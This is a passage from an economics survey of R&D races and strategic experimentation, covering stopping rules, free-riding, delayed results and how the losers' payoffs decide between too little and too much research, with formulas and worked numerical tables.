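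Weeds shows that whether business stealing destroys this option depends on how uncertain the patent's value is. When one firm starts, its rival may lose the opportunity before using it. The firm that starts ignores that loss, so each firm has a reason to start first. In both of the paper's numerical examples, the interest rate is 5 per cent, an active firm has a hazard rate of 0.2 a year, the set-up cost is 1 and the running cost is 0.4 a year. A lone firm that ignored the option would start once the patent was worth 3.25. The table shows the patent values at which firms start when they take the option into account.

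| Yearly volatility of the patent's value | Lone firm | First of two rivals | Second of two rivals | Both at the best common date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.20 | 3.48 | 5.25 | 6.80 |
| 30% | 8.12 | 4.11 | 6.48 | 10.6 |

At the lower volatility, the fear of being second outweighs the value of waiting. One firm starts at a value of 3.48, barely above break-even, and the other follows later. The firms cannot sustain the common start date in the last column, because each would gain by starting earlier.

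At the higher volatility, both firms can wait until the patent is worth 10.6, which is longer than a lone firm would wait. Once the patent is valuable enough, a firm that starts research prompts its rival to start at once, so neither can get a head start. Each can only choose when the race begins, and both prefer a later date. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until one breaks away and the sprint begins. This could also explain why a quiet field sometimes fills with research all at once.

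Two features of the model limit this result. The early, staggered start is also an equilibrium at the higher volatility, and Weeds sets it aside because both firms do better by waiting. The firms must also see each other start immediately. If a firm could start in secret, its rival would not respond, and the threat of a response would no longer keep both firms waiting.

Whether the joint delay is too long again depends on the invention's social value. The common date is the best simultaneous start for the two firms, judged by the patent's value alone. If the invention were always worth twice as much to society as the patent is to its owner, a planner choosing one date for both firms would start them when the patent is worth 5.3 instead of 10.6. The firms would then be waiting far too long, and a race to start first, with starts at patent values of 4.11 and 6.48, would come closer to what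 is best for society.

### Problems left open

In Lee and Wilde's model, everyone races to solve the same problem. Researchers can usually choose among problems, and once one is solved, nobody can work on it later. Hopenhayn and Squintani ask how a fixed number of researchers divide themselves among problems of different value when whoever solves a problem receives its full social value.

The simplest example has two researchers, two periods and two problems, one worth 3 and the other worth 1. In each period, a researcher working alone on a problem solves it with probability 3/8, and two working on the same problem solve it with probability 1/2. If there were only one period, a planner would be indifferent between assigning both researchers to the more valuable problem and assigning one to each problem, since either plan yields 1.5 on average.

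The second period determines the planner's choice. If both researchers start on the valuable problem, they are more likely to have solved it by the second period, which then has an expected value of 1.00. If they start on different problems, that value is 1.05, so the planner separates them. A researcher who expects the other to work on the valuable problem expects 1.25 from joining in and 0.90 from taking the lesser one, so both choose the valuable problem. Taking the lesser problem would leave better problems for the second period, but she counts only half of that benefit because her rival gets the other half.

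The planner's gain from solving a problem worth $z$ is $z-\tilde v(z)$, where $\tilde v(z)$ is the value of the problem while it is still open, and this value is higher for better problems. A racer counts all of $z$ as her gain, because after a success she moves on to another problem. Crowding has made all the active problems equally attractive to a newcomer, so she doesn't care which of them remain. This is the same comparison between $U$ and $W$, applied to a whole field with so many researchers that each one's share of the benefit is practically zero.

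Competing researchers solve the good problems too soon and leave too few of them open. In a version of the model where new problems keep arriving and researchers pay a cost whenever they switch problems, competition produces the same long-run flow of solutions as a social planner would, but the cost of the extra moves cancels the gains. The total value of research is no higher than if everyone worked on the least valuable problem that anyone still finds worth attempting. Even when researchers never switch, crowding alone can lower the value of research. For one family of distributions of problem values, the planner's allocation is worth up to 20 per cent more than the competitive one.

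The total amount of research is fixed in this model, so overinvestment in some problems means underinvestment in others. Researchers in each race may be working as hard as they can while a less fashionable problem that the planner would assign researchers to has too few or none. Hopenhayn and Squintani argue that this happens because nobody owns an unsolved problem. An owner would hire researchers only until the gain from a quicker solution matched the loss of the open problem. They credit Mortensen (1982) with proving that a single patent race is efficient under such ownership. A patent cannot provide this ownership, because it gives the solver a right to the answer only after the problem is solved.

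The distortion requires some friction. If researchers could switch problems at no cost and did not get in one another's way, they would all work on the best remaining problem, which is also what a planner would have them do.

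## When to give up if the breakthrough may be impossible

Researchers sometimes give up on a problem because they lose hope of solving it. In 1989 two chemists at the University of Utah, Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, announced that they had produced energy by nuclear fusion at room temperature. According to Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, they went public before checking the experiment because they feared a rival team would beat them. Other laboratories rushed to repeat it, and each had to decide how many failed attempts would justify stopping. Most of them failed, and research on cold fusion dwindled.

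### How fast the belief falls

Let $p_0$ again be the initial probability that the breakthrough is possible, so that the odds in its favour are $p_0/(1-p_0)$. Suppose the group then puts in a total effort $A$ without success. If the breakthrough is impossible, this failure was certain. If it is possible, the failure had probability $e^{-\lambda A}$. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities:

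$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{-\lambda A}.$$

Solving for $p$ gives the formula in the opening section, but the odds are easier to work with. In the running example, with $\lambda=1$ per year, each researcher-year of failure divides the odds by $e\approx2.7$, no matter who did the work. Even odds, a belief of 0.5, fall to one to four, a belief of 0.2, after $\ln 4\approx1.39$ researcher-years.

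The belief $p$ that a breakthrough is possible falls at the rate $\lambda K p(1-p)$, where $K$ is the group's effort. For a given effort, it falls fastest at $p = 1/2$. Two researchers at full effort lose about four percentage points of confidence in the first month, but fewer than three a month once their confidence is down to 20 per cent.

### The stopping rule in a public race

In the public race of Halac and colleagues, with hidden effort, linear costs and no discounting, researchers stop working once the expected gain from a unit of effort, $p\lambda w$, is below its cost, $c$. Nobody slackens before that point either, but this needs an argument.

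Take the $a$-th unit of effort that a researcher puts in, and let $b$ be the effort that her rivals have put in by that time. At the start of the race, the expected net gain from that unit is

$$p_0e^{-\lambda(a+b)}(\lambda w-c)-(1-p_0)\,c .$$

The first term is the chance that the breakthrough is possible and still unmade, times the net gain from a unit of effort in that case. The second is the money she wastes if the breakthrough is impossible. Her gain is smaller when $b$ is larger, and $b$ can only grow with time. She therefore does best to put in every unit as early as she can, and she stops when the expression reaches zero. Setting it to zero gives the stopping belief

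$$p=\frac{c}{\lambda w}.$$

This matches the planner's $c/(\lambda v)$ only if $w=v$, which is why the race reaches the first-best in that case alone.

Business stealing does no damage here, although it does a lot in Loury's race and in Lee and Wilde's. A winner takes from her rivals the value of their places in the race, which shrinks as researchers lose hope of a breakthrough and reaches zero at the stopping belief. A researcher deciding whether to continue for one more day therefore has nothing to steal. Earlier in the race there is something to steal, but she is already working at full capacity, which is also what the planner wants.

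In the running example, with $w=v=1$, both researchers therefore follow the first-best plan, working at full effort for up to 0.69 years each, with a 37.5 per cent chance of success. Because they often succeed sooner, their expected total effort is 1.07 researcher-years, below the maximum of 1.39. The expected value of the race after costs is 0.161. If they give up, there is still a one-in-five chance that the breakthrough is feasible, a risk that a planner would also accept.

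### More rivals, the same amount of research

Solving the odds formula for the effort that brings the belief down to $c/(\lambda w)$ gives the group's total:

$$A^{*}=\frac1\lambda\,\ln\!\left[\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\left(\frac{\lambda w}{c}-1\right)\right].$$

The group does the same total amount of work before giving up however many researchers are in the race, so its chance of success is also the same. In the example race, one researcher would stay for nearly 17 months, two for 8 months, five for a little over 3 and ten for less than 2.

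In Loury's race each added firm raised total spending. When the breakthrough may be impossible, Halac and colleagues point out that rivals do not dilute the prize for the next moment's work, since two researchers practically never succeed at the same instant. A rival affects a researcher's decision to continue only through the evidence from the rival's failures, and a failure is equally bad news whoever has it. This would not hold if the researchers were trying unrelated approaches, because one's failure would then tell the others little.

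Researchers can quit sooner when a breakthrough, if it is possible at all, would come more easily. With productivity $\lambda=1$, they put in 1.39 researcher-years. If they were half as productive, they would put in only 0.81, because each researcher-year would be less likely to succeed. If they were twice as productive, they would also put in less, 1.10, because each month of failure would be stronger evidence that the breakthrough was impossible. Their chance of success still rises with productivity, from 17 per cent at $\lambda=0.5$ to 37.5 per cent at $\lambda=1$ and 44 per cent at $\lambda=2$.

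Real competitors also differ in their costs. Moscarini and Squintani (2010), in *Competitive experimentation with private information*, note that when firms share all their information, each quits at a time that depends on its own cost and prize. Suppose one of the two researchers in the example pays 0.3 a year instead of 0.2. She leaves when the belief reaches 0.3, after about five months, and the other works alone for another six and a half months, until the belief reaches 0.2. The total is again 1.39 researcher-years. The contestant who stays longest therefore determines how much research the group does, and others leaving early does not by itself mean that a problem will get too little work.

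### A prize below the social value

The amount of research does depend on the prize. Like the lone researcher in the opening section, two racers stop when the probability that the breakthrough is possible falls to 0.2, even when the breakthrough is worth more to society than the prize. The table holds the prize at 1 and varies the social value. Whatever the social value, the racers work 0.69 years each and together have a 37.5 per cent chance of making the breakthrough.

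| Social value | Planner stops at | Years of work each | Chance of success | Net value, planner | Net value, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 16.7% | 0.009 | −0.026 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 37.5% | 0.161 | 0.161 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 44.4% | 0.580 | 0.536 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 1.59 | 47.9% | 1.982 | 1.661 |

This is underinvestment without free-riding. Neither researcher benefits from the other's work, which can only take the prize from her or bring bad news. Together they do exactly as much research as either would have done alone.

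When the project's social value is twice the prize, society loses only about 8 per cent of what the project could be worth, because the work left undone is the least promising. At five times the prize, the loss is 16 per cent. The first row shows the opposite error, a race that goes on too long and does more harm than good. This can happen with a drug that mostly takes patients from an equally good older one, because it may earn its maker more than its health benefits are worth.

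When the racers' only remaining choice is when to quit, they do too little research whenever the social value of a breakthrough exceeds the prize. The two racers in the last section, who could work faster by spending more and knew that a breakthrough would come, did too much research until the social value passed about 5.5 times the prize. Halac and colleagues think social value is likely to exceed the prize for medical innovations and scientific discoveries. They also show that when the prize budget is too small, a contest that hides successes and splits the prize can sometimes do better than the public race.

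### Effort that tapers off

The researchers above work at full effort and then stop abruptly because every unit of effort is assumed to cost the same. In *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, Malueg and Tsutsui (1997) assume that faster work costs disproportionately more. Their firms do not know the hazard rate, and as time passes without success they grow more pessimistic, spend less and may eventually leave the race. At a given level of optimism, a firm tends to spend more when it has more competitors. But more competitors also mean more failures to learn from, so firms become pessimistic faster, and Malueg and Tsutsui find that spending over time need not be higher in a race with more firms.

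A variant of the running example shows both effects. Let effort $k$ cost $k^2/2$ a year, plus 0.02 a year to keep the laboratory open, with no discounting and $w=v=1$. The cost per unit of effort is then lowest at a pace of 0.2, where it equals 0.2, as before. The table gives each researcher's effort as the belief falls.

| Who decides | Belief 50% | Belief 33% | Belief 20% | Longest the search can last |
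|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with two researchers | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 42 months |
| Two racers | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.20, then quit | 31 months |
| Five racers | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.20, then quit | 11 months |

The five racers start faster than the two, but their belief that the breakthrough is possible falls so much sooner that within four months each of them is working less than each of the two. All the racers quit at the same belief as the planner and have the same chance of success. They work too fast early on, when the belief is high and each can still gain at the others' expense, but this excess speed disappears as the belief nears 0.2. If the social value were 2, the planner would continue at the same slow pace until the belief reached 0.1. The racers would then work too fast at the beginning and give up too soon, so a single race can show both overinvestment and underinvestment.

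Halac and colleagues also find that, in their contests, rising costs move effort towards the start of the race but don't change the stopping belief, because that depends only on the cost of the last unit.

Whether a firm formally quits depends on the cost of staying in the race. According to Hussain, the firms in Malueg and Tsutsui's model leave at a definite date because each pays a fixed cost at every moment. Without that cost, they would do less and less research but never leave. Hussain solves a race of this kind exactly and finds that a firm's effort equals the probability it assigns to the breakthrough being possible, times the effort it would choose if it were sure. In the long run, effort in his model settles at a steady low level, which he compares with the small amount of cold fusion research that has persisted. This long-run result is doubtful because his model, like Reinganum's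 1982 model, discounts the costs but not the prize. Research therefore becomes steadily cheaper relative to the prize, which keeps effort from dying out. With no discounting at all, effort would fall towards zero.

### Results that arrive late

So far we have assumed that a success becomes public immediately. In many fields, though, the result comes long after the work. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) cites a median of 7.3 years from a new drug's first human trial to its approval. A researcher who starts today therefore risks not only that the breakthrough is impossible, but also that someone else has already made it and is waiting for the data.

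Klein and colleagues study a line of investors who arrive one after another. Each decides once how much to invest, between 0 and 1, and learns the outcome after a fixed lag $\Delta$. Everyone sees all past investments and all results as they come in. The first success to arrive wins the prize and ends the race, so anyone whose results are still pending gets nothing. Let $B_t$ be the effort whose results are pending at time $t$. An investor who arrives then puts in everything she has if

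$$p_t\,e^{-\lambda B_t}>\frac{c\,e^{r\Delta}}{\lambda w},$$

and nothing if the inequality runs the other way. The left side is the chance that the breakthrough is possible and that no pending experiment has made it. The right side is the old stopping belief, raised because the prize comes later than the cost. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a lag of 7.3 years doubles it.

In the running example, with one investor at each moment, a one-year lag and a 10 per cent discount rate, the threshold is 0.221 and the race goes as follows.

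| Months | Investment |
|---|---|
| 0 to 9.8 | 1 |
| 9.8 to 12 | 0 |
| 12 to 21.8 | 0.50, falling to 0.31 |
| 21.8 to 24 | 0 |
| 24 to 33.8 | 0.15, falling to 0.07 |

In the tenth month no results have come in, so an arriving investor still thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the breakthrough is possible. But she stays out because, if it is possible, there is a 56 per cent chance that one of the pending experiments has already achieved it. The first results arrive from month 12. Each failure makes newcomers more pessimistic, but it also removes a competitor who might have been ahead of them. The second effect is stronger, so investment resumes. From the end of the first burst, each investor invests $p_t$ times as much as the investor who arrived one lag earlier. If that investor stayed out, so does she, and the first pause therefore repeats every year.

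Such pauses occur only when the lag is long, more than about ten months in this example. With a shorter lag, investment drops and then declines without a pause. Klein and colleagues illustrate the choice with Didier Queloz, who began his doctorate in 1992 and joined Michel Mayor's search for planets around other stars. Years of failure had made the discovery look less likely, but had also driven competitors away. Queloz and Mayor found the first such planet in 1995.

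Total investment is the same as a single funding agency would choose if it paid all the costs and received the same prize. Nobody free-rides, since each investor has only one chance to invest. But too much of the money is invested early. An agency would hold back some of the early money until the first results were in, whereas each investor must decide now or never. Everyone who invests after the first burst has an expected profit of zero. In the example, the later investment raises the chance of success from 28 to 36 per cent and costs as much as that increase is worth.

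Klein and colleagues suggest that their model may explain why many firms' research spending stops and starts, although lumpy costs of starting and expanding projects could also produce this pattern. The pauses in the model disappear if investing faster costs disproportionately more, though spending can still rise and fall when the lag is neither very short nor very long. If the length of the lag is uncertain, there are only finitely many pauses.

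The outcome is worse if investors can also choose when to invest. They then invest at the same time, at the start and again after each batch of results, as long as they remain hopeful enough. In the example there is only one batch, of 1.94 researcher-years. If all of it fails, their belief that the breakthrough is possible drops to 0.13, far below the 0.22 at which a lone investor would have stopped. The cost equals the expected value of the prize, so with $v=w$ society gains nothing from the race.

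## Free-riding on other researchers' experiments

In the races of the last section, a researcher can learn from her rivals' failures but can only lose from their success. In other settings, one person's success helps everyone. Keller and colleagues give the example of oil companies that can each drill at the same unexplored site, which may be far richer than their current one or completely barren. The first company to strike oil there proves to the others that they should move their rigs too. Until then, each company would rather let another pay for the dry holes.

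Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, extended the standard problem of one person choosing between a known and an unknown option to several people who watch one another's results. Each person's results are then a public good, so everyone is tempted to leave the experiments to the others. Bolton and Harris also found an encouragement effect that works against this temptation. A researcher who expects her colleagues to experiment later has a reason to do more now, because good results would lead them to experiment sooner, and she would learn from their results too.

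In Bolton and Harris's model, the unknown option pays a noisy, continuous income, so beliefs constantly drift slightly up or down. Keller and colleagues replaced this income with rare successes, any one of which proves that the option is good. Their version is much easier to solve, and the encouragement effect disappears.

### The game with a decisive success

At every moment, each of $N$ researchers divides one unit of effort between a safe activity and an uncertain project. Full effort on the safe activity earns $s$ a year. The project is either good for everyone or bad for everyone. If it is good, full effort produces successes at a hazard rate $\lambda$, each success brings a payment, and the average income is $g$, which is more than $s$. If it is bad, it never pays anything. The researchers see one another's effort and results.

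After the first success, whoever has it, all $N$ researchers therefore know that the project is good, and each works on it full-time and earns $g$. Before the first success, their shared belief $p$ that the project is good falls with every failure, exactly as in the public race.

Suppose $s=1$, $g=2$, a good project succeeds on average once in ten years of full effort ($\lambda=0.1$), and the discount rate $r$ is 10 per cent a year. Each success must then pay 20 on average. Keller and colleagues write $\mu$ for $r/\lambda$, which is 1 here.

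A myopic researcher, who looks only at current income, gives up at a belief of $s/g$, or 0.5.

A more patient researcher working alone also counts the future income from a success. A success pays her 20 at once and raises her income from 1 to 2 a year for good, which is worth another 10. This extra 10 is the option value of experimentation. A year of full effort costs her the safe income of 1 and succeeds with a probability of about $0.1p$. The gain of $0.1p\times30$ equals the cost at $p=1/3$, so she continues well past the point where the myopic researcher stops.

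If two researchers cooperate, a success is worth 40 to them, since it raises the colleague's income too, and they should continue until the belief is 0.25. For ten researchers a success is worth 120, and the first-best stopping belief is 0.083. The general formula is

$$p^*_N=\frac{\mu s}{(\mu+N)(g-s)+\mu s}.$$

With $N=1$, the formula gives the patient player's threshold in Thomas's model. The table shows how much research it implies if the researchers start with a belief of 50 per cent.

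| Researchers cooperating | Stopping belief | Total effort before giving up | Chance of abandoning a good project |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.33 | 6.9 researcher-years | 50% |
| Two | 0.25 | 11.0 researcher-years | 33% |
| Ten | 0.083 | 24.0 researcher-years | 9% |

Here the right amount of research grows with the number of researchers, because each additional researcher can also use the result. In the public race, the right amount did not depend on the number of researchers.

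### Why ten researchers do no more than one

Now suppose the ten researchers act separately. When the belief has fallen to 0.30 and nobody else is working, another year of effort costs a researcher 1 and brings her an expected gain of 0.9. It would also bring the other nine a combined expected gain of 2.7, but she receives none of that, so she stops.

The research cannot end before the belief falls to one third, because at any higher belief a researcher who saw everyone else idle would gain by working alone. In most equilibria, it also cannot continue past that point. If somebody is the last to work, nobody will follow her, so she faces the same choice as a researcher with no colleagues and stops at the same belief. Keller and colleagues prove that research stops at one third in the only symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium. It also stops there in every equilibrium in which each researcher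 either works full-time or rests and switches between the two a finite number of times.

Renault and colleagues reach the same conclusion without restricting attention to Markov strategies. In their version, two players take turns deciding whether to run one more experiment. When all results are public, barring exact ties, the players in every Nash equilibrium give up after running as many failed experiments between them as one player would run alone. Equilibria can differ in who runs the experiments and when.

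The ten researchers in the example therefore do 6.9 researcher-years of work in total when 24 would be best, and they abandon a good project half the time instead of one time in eleven. Keller and colleagues treat this as very strong evidence of free-riding. Strictly speaking, though, a researcher who quits when her belief falls to one third is not leaving the work to others, since they all quit too. From the group's point of view, she makes the same mistake as the lone researcher whose prize is below the social value, because a success is worth 30 to the person who has it and $20+10N$ to the group. Substituting these two numbers for the prize and the social value in the earlier rules $c/(\lambda w)$ and $c/(\lambda v)$, with a cost of 1, gives exactly the two stopping beliefs.

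### Why effort tapers off

Free-riding in the narrower sense begins while the project is still worth pursuing. Take two researchers whose belief is 0.40. An hour of work by either gives both the same information, but only the one who works puts in the effort. Each therefore prefers to rest and watch if the other is working full-time, and to work if the other is resting.

If the two behave alike, they must therefore settle at an effort between these extremes, at which each is indifferent between working a little more and a little less. For an indifferent researcher, a unit of her own effort brings benefits exactly equal to its cost in lost income, $s-gp$. A unit of a colleague's effort brings her the same benefit free of charge. If $u(p)$ is the value of her position, expressed as a yearly income, what she gains above the safe income must come from her $N-1$ colleagues, so

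$$u(p)-s=(N-1)\,k\,(s-gp),\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad k=\frac{u(p)-s}{(N-1)(s-gp)}.$$

As the belief falls towards one third, the numerator shrinks to zero while the cost in the denominator grows. In the example, both researchers work full-time until the belief falls to 0.456. Each works at 79 per cent of full effort when the belief is 0.45, 14 per cent when it is 0.40 and less than 1 per cent when it is 0.35.

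Adding researchers makes this worse. While effort is tapering, the value $u(p)$ does not depend on the number of researchers, so the formula implies that a larger group does less work in total. At a belief of 0.40, a lone researcher works full-time, two researchers together do 27 per cent as much work, and ten do 15 per cent.

The slowdown is so severe that a pair learns more slowly than one person. Starting from 50 per cent, a lone researcher who keeps failing takes four years to bring the belief down to 40 per cent, while the pair takes four and a half. The fall from 40 to 36 per cent takes her less than two years, but it takes the pair about nineteen. Their belief approaches one third without ever reaching it, so the project has no official end date.

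### Taking turns

A lone researcher works full-time until the belief falls to some chosen level and then quits for good, and a planner would want everyone in a group to follow a rule of this kind. But there is no Markov perfect equilibrium in which everyone does so.

Suppose that two researchers, A and B, both plan to quit when the belief falls to one third. Just before that point, each would do better to rest and let the other finish. Suppose instead that B plans to quit earlier and leave the last stretch to A. Shortly before quitting, B is willing to work, because the sooner the belief falls to her quitting level, the sooner she can free-ride. But A prefers to rest while B is still working, because this delays the point at which he must work alone. Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, show that the same problem arises with any number of researchers.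 Whoever plans to quit last gains by resting when the belief is at the level where the second-to-last plans to quit.

Researchers who work either full-time or not at all must therefore swap roles at least once. In the simplest such equilibrium in the example, both work until the belief falls to 0.458. A then rests while B works until it falls to 0.436, and then A works alone until it falls to one third. At least one person is always working full-time, so the search ends within about six years.

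The next table compares the arrangements for two researchers who start at 50 per cent. The last column gives the average value to each of them as a steady yearly income. The safe activity alone would give 1.

| Arrangement | Belief at which research ends | Longest the search can last | Value per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher alone | 0.33 | 6.9 years | 1.125 |
| Two, equal and tapering effort | 0.33, never reached | No limit | 1.147 |
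| Two, taking turns with one swap | 0.33 | 6.1 years | 1.167 |
| Two, both at full effort until 0.33 | 0.33 | 3.5 years | 1.177 |
| Two cooperating | 0.25 | 5.5 years | 1.192 |

With tapering effort, the pair gets only a third of what cooperation could add to working alone. Taking turns gets them about three-fifths, even in this equilibrium, which is the most lopsided of its kind. B's payoff is 1.190 and A's is 1.143, so A would be very slightly better off under equal effort. If the two swap more often, they share the burden more evenly, work together for longer, and get a higher average payoff. Total research stays at 6.9 researcher-years throughout, so the whole gain comes from doing it sooner.

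Keller and colleagues also found that more research can get done if the turns keep getting shorter without end. Nobody then has a last turn, so the argument that stops research at one third no longer applies. Each short turn is worth taking because it leads to the colleague's next one. If a researcher skips her turn, the belief does not fall, and her colleague, who is waiting for it to fall, does not start. With these shorter turns, research can continue almost to the first-best belief of 0.25, but it is still too slow because only one person works at a time.

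This last result depends on treating time as continuous. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, let researchers change their effort only at regular intervals and found no counterpart to the endless alternation, however short the intervals. Real laboratories cannot take infinitely many turns in a finite time, so the equilibria that end at one third look like the better guide.

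### When a success is only a hint

Keller and colleagues explain why their model has no encouragement effect. A researcher would continue past the point at which she would give up alone only if her work made others more likely to experiment later and their later experiments were useful to her. Only a success could make her colleagues resume experimenting, but after a success she would already know everything about the project and have no use for their experiments.

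Keller and Rady change this by letting a bad project also succeed, but less often than a good one. A promising result then raises everyone's belief that the project is good without making them certain. Colleagues who had given up return to the project, and the researcher who kept working learns from what they find. In every Markov perfect equilibrium of the model, at least one researcher keeps working at beliefs where a lone researcher would stop.

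The encouragement effect can be small. Hörner and colleagues work out an example with five researchers, in which a good project succeeds once a year on average and a bad one once in five years. A lone researcher gives up when their estimate of the probability that the project is good falls to 0.455. In the symmetric equilibrium the five give up at 0.450, while the first-best is to continue until 0.270, so encouragement closes less than 3 per cent of the gap. When Hörner and colleagues add a noisy, continuous income that is slightly higher if the project is good, as in Bolton and Harris's model, the five continue until about 0.40. The first-best is still 0.27, so most of the gap remains.

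### Punishing those who slack

All these equilibria except Renault and colleagues' are Markov perfect, so players cannot punish one another for failing to experiment earlier. Hörner and colleagues argue that much of the inefficiency comes from this restriction rather than from the problem itself.

They study plans in which everyone works as long as the belief is above some level, and if anyone rests when she should be working, all the others stop. A random draw that everyone can see may later bring the group back to work. Just above the first-best stopping belief, the project is too unpromising for anyone to pursue alone, so a researcher who rests there ends all research, including her own. Like the planner, she has to choose between everyone experimenting and no one experimenting, and she makes the same decision.

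Whether the threat works depends on what the researchers may learn while carrying it out. When income is continuous and noisy, good news arrives often and in small amounts, so the belief stays in the range where stopping is each person's best reply to the others' stopping. Free-riding then does no damage if researchers can revise their effort frequently enough. When income comes as occasional successes that only hint at the project's quality, the threat works fully if one success raises the belief so little that a lone researcher would still not want to work. For a group of five, this requires that a bad project succeed more than a fifth as often as a good one. When successes are more informative than that, the threat helps only partly. In the numerical example, the five researchers can sustain full effort down to a belief of 0.399, still far above 0.270.

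If one success settles the question, punishment cannot extend the search. Suppose the two researchers in the earlier example have agreed to work until the belief is 0.30, and one of them considers resting on the last day. If her colleague succeeds that day, the project is known to be good, and he cannot keep her from using it. If he fails, the research ends anyway. Either way, nothing he does afterwards depends on whether she worked. By resting, she gives up only her own chance of a success, worth 0.9 a year at this belief, and saves 1, so she rests. The same reasoning then applies to the day before, and so on, until the research again stops at a belief of one third.

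When the belief is above one third, punishments do help. Close to one third, the game can continue in more than one way, some better for the researchers than others, and the threat of a worse one keeps them working earlier. Both can then work full-time until the belief is almost one third, which achieves about three-quarters of the gain from cooperation (fourth row of the table). Punishment can therefore stop researchers from working too slowly, but not from stopping too early. It also requires that researchers see one another's effort, and Hörner and colleagues caution that other ways of dividing time into steps might give different results.

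### What the onlookers receive

This game differs from a race only because each researcher gains 10 when somebody else succeeds. This gain makes her willing to wait for her colleagues' results, and it makes the first-best amount of research grow with the size of the group.

In a pure winner-take-all race, the losers gain nothing from the winner's success. Suppose the first success paid 30 to whoever achieved it, the others went back to their safe income, and the costs and probabilities were unchanged. This would be the public race again. Two such racers would also give up when their belief fell to one third, but neither would rest while the other worked.

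## How the losers' payoff decides between too little and too much effort

The public race and the game of shared learning are both special cases of Wu's model of joint research. As in the game of shared learning, each of $N$ researchers divides her effort between safe work, which earns $\pi_s$ a year, and an uncertain project. Unlike in that game, the first success ends the project. The winner receives a one-off reward $R_w$ and then $\pi_w$ a year, while each loser receives a one-off $R_l$ and then $\pi_l$ a year.

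Losing is neutral if it leaves a researcher exactly as well off as if she had simply gone back to her ordinary work for good. Her one-off payment must then make up for any change in her income, valued at the discount rate $r$:

$$R_l=\frac{\pi_s-\pi_l}{r}.$$

Wu proves that the first-best is a Markov perfect equilibrium if and only if this equation holds, and that it is then the only such equilibrium. Researchers free-ride and give up too soon if losers gain from a rival's breakthrough, and carry on too long if the breakthrough harms the losers. The equation stays the same when researchers cannot see one another's effort.

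### Three tests for a unit of research

Let $\ell$ be a loser's net gain from someone else's breakthrough, which is $R_l$ minus the right-hand side of the equation. Let $w$ be the winner's net gain, and let $c=\pi_s$, since the cost of effort is the income a researcher gives up. The researchers' combined gain is $v=w+(N-1)\ell$.

A unit of effort at belief $p$ succeeds with probability $p\lambda$. Wu's proof relies on three critical beliefs, each corresponding to a different question about that unit.

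| Question | The answer is yes if the belief is above |
|---|---|
| Does the group gain if somebody does it? | $c/(\lambda v)$ |
| Will a researcher do it if nobody else will? | $c/(\lambda w)$ |
| Would she rather do it herself than have a colleague do it? | $c/(\lambda(w-\ell))$ |

The last row contains $w-\ell$ because a researcher collects $w$ if her own work succeeds and $\ell$ if a colleague's does.

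If losing is neutral, $\ell$ is zero and all three beliefs are the same, so a researcher wants to do the work herself exactly as long as the group wants somebody to do it. If losers gain, she first starts to prefer leaving the work to others, then becomes unwilling to do it even if nobody else will, and the group stops benefiting from it only after that. If losers suffer, she will keep working alone after the group would be better off stopping, and she will persist even longer if a rival is working anyway, to keep the rival from winning.

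### Why the winner's reward drops out

Wu's equation has no term for the winner. Suppose a sponsor adds 1 to the winner's reward and leaves the losers' payoffs unchanged. Each researcher's success is then worth 1 more to her and to the group, so both are willing to continue to a lower belief. If the two stopping beliefs were equal before, they remain equal. A researcher already weighs her own reward correctly against her own cost, but she ignores how her success affects the others, and the winner's reward does not change that effect.

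Halac and colleagues' condition for the public race, that the prize $w$ must equal the social value $v$, is consistent with this even though it concerns only the prize. Since $v=w+(N-1)\ell$, $v$ equals $w$ exactly when the losers' payoff $\ell$ is zero.

Wu's total counts only the researchers, so neutral losers are not enough for efficiency when people outside the race also benefit. If patients or consumers gain an amount $b$, the social value is $w+(N-1)\ell+b$, and the prize equals this value only if the harm to the losers cancels the benefit to outsiders.

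### The running example with different losers

The next table applies these tests to the running example of two researchers. It keeps their combined gain at 1 and the discount rate at 10 per cent, so the planner always stops at 0.20. Only the division of the gain changes. The two researchers follow the same plan in every row.

| Winner gains | Loser gains | Researchers give up at | Eventual chance of a breakthrough | Total value |
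|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.07 to 0.10 | 44 to 46% | 0.110 to 0.135 |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.14 to 0.17 | 40 to 42% | 0.152 to 0.156 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 | 37.5% | 0.158 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 33% | 0.147 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 17% | 0.019 |

A researcher loses 0.2 if a rival's success permanently cuts her ordinary income from 0.20 to 0.18 a year. The belief at which the researchers stop can then fall anywhere within a range, because each one's best plan depends on the other's. At a belief of 0.15, neither would continue alone, since a unit of effort costs 0.2 and has an expected return of only $0.15\times1.2=0.18$. But suppose her rival will continue until the belief reaches 0.143. A fixed amount of work then remains for the two of them, and every unit she does is one that her rival doesn't do. If that unit succeeds, she gains 1.2 instead of losing 0.2, a difference of 1.4, so doing it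 herself is worth $0.15\times1.4=0.21$, more than the cost of 0.2. Both therefore continue, although both would be better off if they agreed to stop earlier.

For some payoffs, Wu also finds a stranger equilibrium in which researchers stop at the first-best belief only because they would all start again if the belief fell any lower. After slightly bad news, they would all resume the project they had just abandoned.

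When the loser gains, free-riding does more damage than the stopping belief suggests. If the loser gains 0.2, both researchers work at full effort until the belief falls to 0.33, which takes about four months. They then slow down so sharply that the belief takes more than a year to fall from 0.33 to 0.30, by which point each works at 2 per cent of full effort.

An equal split is far worse. A success is then worth the same to a researcher whoever has it, so she never prefers to do the work herself. Even at the initial belief of 50 per cent, each works at less than half a per cent of full effort, and the chance of a breakthrough within ten years is below 4 per cent. If instead one does all the work and the other rests, neither wants to change her plan, and the search ends within five months. The total value is then 0.091, nearly five times as much as when both behave alike, but the one who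 works bears all the cost.

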